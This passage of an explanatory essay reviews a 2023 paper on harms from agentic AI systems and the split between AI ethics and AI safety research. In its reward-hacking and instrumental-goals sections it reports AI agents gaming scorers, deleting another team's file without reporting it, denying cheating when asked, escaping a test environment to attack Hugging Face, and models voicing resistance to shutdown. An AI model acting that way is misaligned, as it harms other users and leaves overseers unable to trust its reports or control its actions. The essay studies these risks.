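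Taking power back could be difficult. Designers struggle to specify the right objective, and a system trained on the right one may still behave differently in a new environment. People would also need to understand a long series of connected decisions, which they can't do by examining each one separately. The paper draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that political authority is legitimate only if people can know the reasons for its decisions. On this view, people would be wronged if a machine set their tax rates for reasons nobody could follow, even if the rates were excellent.

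*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four others, develops the gradual version at length. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that need weakens, and people lose influence through voting, working and spending. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, for example if economic power shapes political decisions. The paper argues that this could end in permanent disempowerment, which it counts as an existential catastrophe, a claim that goes well beyond the 2023 paper. The later work strengthens the reasoning but does not independently confirm it, because Krueger helped write both papers and the later argument is also conceptual.

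In the other scenario, power passes to a few people. The sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call them the "coding elite", a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms behind much of modern life. Chan and colleagues expected more agentic systems to strengthen this group. Scaling is expensive, so large industrial laboratories would build the most agentic systems and profit most from them. Those systems could also take over work that software could not yet do, such as running a business or deciding national economic policy.

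OpenAI's finances support the point about expense, since few companies could spend at its rate. But Forlini also cites a report that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering its target, so a place in this elite is not secure. Expense is also a weak reason to blame agency, because chip factories and oil refineries are expensive too and have little agency. The second reason depends more directly on agency, since a system can replace managers or officials only if it can work without step-by-step instructions.

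The two scenarios assume different degrees of control. Power can concentrate in the coding elite only if its members control their systems well enough to benefit from them, which is close to what people who call AI a tool believe. The scenario in which humans lose power altogether requires even the owners to lose control. Both could happen, one after the other, if a company used its agents to gain a dominant position and then could no longer follow what they were doing.

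### Reward hacking

The evidence has grown most for reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The paper's example is a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The program was supposed to finish the race, but its training rewarded the game's score, so it left the course and drove in circles indefinitely, earning a high score. Chan and colleagues connect such failures with goal-directedness. They also cite research by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which larger models or longer training sometimes abruptly increased reward hacking, because more capable systems are better at finding loopholes.

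By December 2026, outsiders could compare how often commercial models cheated. The security company Gray Swan runs safety tests and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

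These results count against a simple rule that more capable agents cheat more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is much larger than that uncertainty. All the models acted as agents in the same scenarios, so much of the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. Even a rate as low as 0.8%, if it held in everyday use, would mean that agents cheated in 8,000 of every million runs.

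Agency matters more to the consequences of cheating. The boat harmed nobody because it could act only inside a game. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The loophole was no more sophisticated than the boat's, but the agent had direct access to other people's work.

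Cheating is also hard to detect by asking the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

### Stating a goal and pursuing it

Researchers call the intermediate aims in Omohundro's argument, such as staying switched on, convergent instrumental goals. The 2023 paper's evidence for these came from Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022), who questioned language models about their goals. Models trained with more reinforcement learning could be more likely to express such goals, including gaining wealth and persuading the operator not to shut them off, though apparently no designer or operator had told them to. Since reinforcement learning plausibly makes a language model more agentic, Chan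 and colleagues took this as some evidence that more agentic models can be more likely to express these goals.

They warned against overstating it, because expressing a desire to pursue a goal "is different from actually pursuing the goal". They were right, since training could have taught a model to talk like a character who wants to survive without changing what the model would do if it had the chance to act.

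In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Faisal writes that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

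In the ExploitGym case, agents gained unauthorized access and used it to pursue a score. Gaining access was an instrumental goal, and it depended on the underspecification and direct access that the 2023 paper describes. The behavior was narrower than what Omohundro predicted, because the agents were trying to fool a particular scoring program. The incident is closer to the boat driving in circles than to a machine that accumulates money or resists being unplugged.

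## Did the paper connect the two research communities, and how was it received?

Chan and colleagues wrote for FATE researchers, so they start with earlier FATE work on slow or widespread harms, including unfair hiring algorithms, privacy breaches and the environmental impact of large language models, and then turn to recommenders that manipulate their users. Their source on environmental impact is "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors would soon object to the pause letter.

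Chan and colleagues introduce loss of control in a similar way. FATE researchers had documented how automated decisions can disempower individuals, for example by subjecting them to oppressive institutions. Their paper extends this to whole communities, which makes loss of control a question about who governs, a subject already familiar at FAccT.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" takes the ideas of reward hacking and instrumental goals from AI safety research and leaves them until last, under the heading "Harms Yet To Be Identified". Even there, the explanation suits a FATE reader. The paper calls reward hacking an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. It adds that designers who know about the danger might release a system anyway if other people would suffer the harm. On this account, reward hacking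 is partly a technical failure and partly an ordinary case of a company exposing the public to harm from its product.

Chan and colleagues invite FATE researchers to study a new class of systems but ask almost nothing of AI safety researchers.

### Shared remedies

The remedies draw on both fields. Chan and colleagues propose simulations and small studies, but caution that a test that reveals no harm does not prove the system safe. If a test does reveal a possible harm, they say researchers should investigate how far it would appear in practice.

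They also recommend reward reports, which Thomas Gilbert and colleagues designed to record what a system appears to be optimising for. These may be the best example of a shared tool, because they resemble the documentation FATE researchers already use and address AI safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue the wrong objective. Metrics of agency would also be useful to both fields, because researchers could use them to check whether harm increases with agency. The case of the rent-setting software gives some reason to doubt that it does.

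Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 FATE campaign against using deep learning to predict criminality as a precedent for the agency threshold in sensitive sectors. The precedent is only partial, because the campaigners opposed one purpose, whereas a threshold would keep a whole class of systems out of a sector, whatever their purpose.

Limits on computing power would slow the growth of agency in AI systems and give researchers more time to prepare. Enforcing these limits would require tracking who uses how much, which Chan and colleagues admit carries serious privacy risks. A FATE researcher could reasonably reject the idea for that reason. Chan and colleagues also discuss democratic control over data, which the most advanced systems need as well as computing power. That idea fits more easily with FATE researchers' concern about corporate power.

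### Chan's motives and funding

Chan's own concerns went well beyond those in the paper. In *Alan Chan*, an undated profile on the Future of Life Institute's website from his time at Mila, he explained why he cared about existential safety. He saw a more than 30% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, before 2035. He thought no method of making such a system reliably do what its overseers intend was on track to be ready by then.

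Chan therefore wanted to develop tests that would act as "warning shots" for policymakers. He also wanted threshold metrics, so that nobody would deploy a model that exceeded an agreed amount of, for example, "non-myopia". A non-myopic model considers distant consequences, which is close to what the FAccT paper calls long-term planning, and Chan's proposal is close to the paper's agency threshold. He justified such a threshold to FATE researchers by citing harm in fields such as health care and criminal justice, and gave a different reason to people worried about existential risk.

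The paper's argument works without the 30% estimate, which the 21 co-authors may not share, so it would be unfair to conclude that the paper is existential-risk advocacy in FATE's vocabulary. But a reader who knows Chan's view can sensibly ask whether it influenced which evidence the paper emphasises.

The funding could raise the same question. In the acknowledgements, Chan reports funding from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, and co-author Yawen Duan reports funding from Longview Philanthropy. All three have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that this movement has heavily influenced AI safety research and treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Timnit Gebru,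 who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots, attacked the movement in a Wired essay for promoting a "dangerous brand" of AI safety.

FATE researchers were already wary of funders' influence. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft drew on medicine and public health, where companies that pay for evaluations of their own products create serious conflicts of interest. They were concerned about the gaps this leaves in the research record. The comparison is loose because a charity has no product to protect, but a charity can still influence which questions researchers have time to study. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, 18 of the 22 authors list no funder, and two of the other four name sources such as the Leverhulme Trust and a Marshall Scholarship.

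### The conversation with Max Kaufmann

In spring 2023, Chan discussed the divide on Michaël Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View* with Max Kaufmann, a research assistant credited in the paper for comments. Trazzi's published outline shows what they talked about, but its chapter titles are in Trazzi's words and mostly don't name a speaker, so they are poor evidence of Chan's views.

One chapter is about whether model evaluations might convince AI safety researchers but not people at FAccT. That difference would be a problem for the plan in Chan's profile, which relies on evaluations to persuade people. The two groups might react differently because an evaluation shows what a model can do in a test, while FATE researchers usually want to know who is using a system and on whom.

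Trazzi titled another chapter "Agentic Models And Longtermism Hinder AI Safety Awareness". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. The FAccT paper does not appeal to longtermism, but it has "agentic" in its title, so it avoids only one of these two obstacles.

Later chapters discuss the claim that AI risk is speculative. One is about whether researchers may focus on immediate harms because they reject speculative claims, and the next is about whether AI safety is a case of Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which holds $100, and promises to repay you $10 trillion. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the promise is honest, multiplying the sum by that probability gives $10,000, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. Most people think this reasoning is flawed, and critics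 suspect the same of arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by the value of the entire future.

The objection doesn't apply well to Chan, because his 30% estimate is not tiny, though it is for the arrival of AGI rather than for a catastrophe. It applies even less to the FAccT paper, which doesn't rely on astronomical stakes. The next chapter in Trazzi's outline suggests a similar reply, that expecting companies to deploy large foundation models (the general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT) is already enough reason to start worrying.

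The outline also lists frustration at the lack of bridge-building between the two communities, then a discussion of attending conferences as a remedy. Chan continued to publish at FAccT. He, Kaufmann and others wrote *Visibility into AI Agents*, which appeared at the 2024 conference in Rio de Janeiro. One attendee's newsletter, Says Maybe's *What the FAccT?*, describes moments of friction there between people with very different views, but also an informative talk with someone from AI safety, probably the writer's longest ever. This is one person's experience, but the talk is the kind of contact the podcast recommended.

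### Who used the definition

By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had recorded about 92 citations of the 2023 paper. Some of these may come from critics, so the total is weak evidence of agreement. Other researchers also used the paper's four characteristics to decide what to study, which is a better sign of its influence.

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, built a public database of 67 agentic systems available at the end of 2024. Because the 2023 paper sets no minimum for any of the four characteristics, they used ChatGPT-4o as a benchmark and excluded systems that were not meaningfully more agentic. They also excluded AutoGPT, one of the 2023 paper's examples, because they considered it a framework for building agents.

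They then recorded 33 pieces of information about each system from public sources and correspondence with developers, 36% of whom replied. Developers were fairly open about how their systems worked, with 70.1% releasing documentation and 49.3% releasing code. They disclosed much less about safety. Only 19.4% of the systems had a public safety policy, 7.5% had published results from internal safety tests, and 9% from external ones. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety.

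The second edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covers 30 widely used products in greater depth. It still cites the 2023 paper but combines its characteristics with later work and gives them new names. It also sets a minimum for each criterion, and a system must meet all four. The criteria correspond only roughly:

| Characteristic in the 2023 paper | Nearest criterion in the second edition | What a system must do |
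|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Generality | Handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks |
| Directness of impact | Environmental interaction | Change things on a computer and choose its own tools |
| Directness of impact | Autonomy | Do most tasks independently, with human input on critical decisions |
| Long-term planning | Goal complexity | Reliably use tools at least three times without help |

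Goal-directedness no longer has its own criterion, and autonomy is a criterion again, although Chan and colleagues had deliberately split it up. The separate minimums avoid the problem of combining everything into one score, but they are fairly crude. For example, nobody has shown that a system becomes more dangerous at its third use of a tool, though three uses are easy to count.

Staufer and colleagues recorded eight safety entries for each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Only four agents had safety documentation specific to the agent and not just to the underlying model. Outsiders had tested three of the agents, or 10%, which is close to the 9% in the first edition. The two samples are too different to show a trend, because the first included many academic projects and the second concentrated on prominent products.

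Neither edition of the Index shows that its authors accepted the 2023 paper's whole argument. Casper and colleagues explicitly decline to endorse any definition of an AI agent and acknowledge the complaint that the term makes software seem human. Staufer and colleagues say in a footnote that they use words such as "agentic" as shorthand for computational processes, and warn that such words can obscure the role of people and institutions. "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" raises the same worry but insists that AI agency is real. Both teams can use the four characteristics in the Index without taking a side on that question.

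Both editions do accept the narrower claim that agency creates new risks. A chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it has written, but an agent can hack a website itself. Staufer and colleagues discuss failures of accountability alongside loss of control, much as the 2023 paper tried to. They write that when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, no single organisation may be clearly responsible.

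But the Index is not a fully independent endorsement, because the definition spread partly through people who had already worked with Chan. Carson Ezell, Kevin Wei and Noam Kolt, who co-wrote the first edition, had already written *Visibility into AI Agents* with him. Duan, a co-author of the 2023 paper, helped produce the second edition, and both editions thank Chan for feedback.

### Licence plates for agents

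Chan's later work deals less with whether systems are agentic and more with the infrastructure that should surround them. In November 2024 he discussed this "agent infrastructure" with the podcaster Daniel Filan in *38.1* (Filan, 2024). The analogy is with road traffic, which needs lane markings, street lights and licence plates as well as safe cars. One proposal was an ID for each agent, which Chan and others had developed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). In 2025 he and seven co-authors published the broader *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. One co-author was the philosopher Seth Lazar, whose account of political authority the 2023 paper had used.

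IDs suit the 2023 paper's position on responsibility. An ID could connect an agent's action to the people responsible for it, much as a licence plate helps the police find a car's owner after a crash. Nobody would have to decide whether the software is "really" an agent. An ID could help a FATE researcher trace a discriminatory decision and an AI safety researcher trace an agent that has escaped its limits. It would not prevent either event, and a dishonest operator might avoid using one.

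Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 only one of the 30 agents they studied, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests so that websites could check where they came from. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

### How far apart the fields remain

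The largest study of the divide, by Roytburg and Miller, measures coauthorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including FAccT, between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (their broader term for the field that includes FATE). By their keywords, 2,874 of these were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609, or 9.5%, covered both.

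They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone.

The overall figure can be higher than both of its parts if every link joins two people whom the study places in one camp or the other. For every 100 links across the divide, the separate percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, fall within a camp. Random pairing would give about 51% with camps of these sizes, so the two camps are more separate than chance would make them.

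The same arithmetic suggests that the figure either leaves out authors with ties to both fields or assigns each of them to one camp. Roytburg and Miller classify 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51%, as mixed. Many of them may have only a slight connection with the other field, since a few matching keywords are enough to make an author mixed. Still, "four out of five collaborations stay within one camp" gives a bleaker impression than "half of the regular authors have touched both subjects", and both come from the same data.

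Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled which authors were labeled safety or ethics, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific collaborators and would appear with almost any division. Their evidence on distance is stronger: only 16.9% of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

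None of this shows whether the gap has narrowed since 2023, because Roytburg and Miller pool all six years. Even a clear trend would be hard to credit to one paper. Counting co-authored papers also misses the kind of connection that Chan and colleagues mainly tried to make. If a FATE researcher read their paper and began working alone on agents, the number of collaborations between the two communities would not change.

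Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two complaints, and the 2023 paper addresses only one of them. Many ethics researchers think existential risk distracts from present harms, while safety researchers may find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller write that the two fields' empirical standards are currently "almost entirely disjoint". They propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while also treating different groups fairly.
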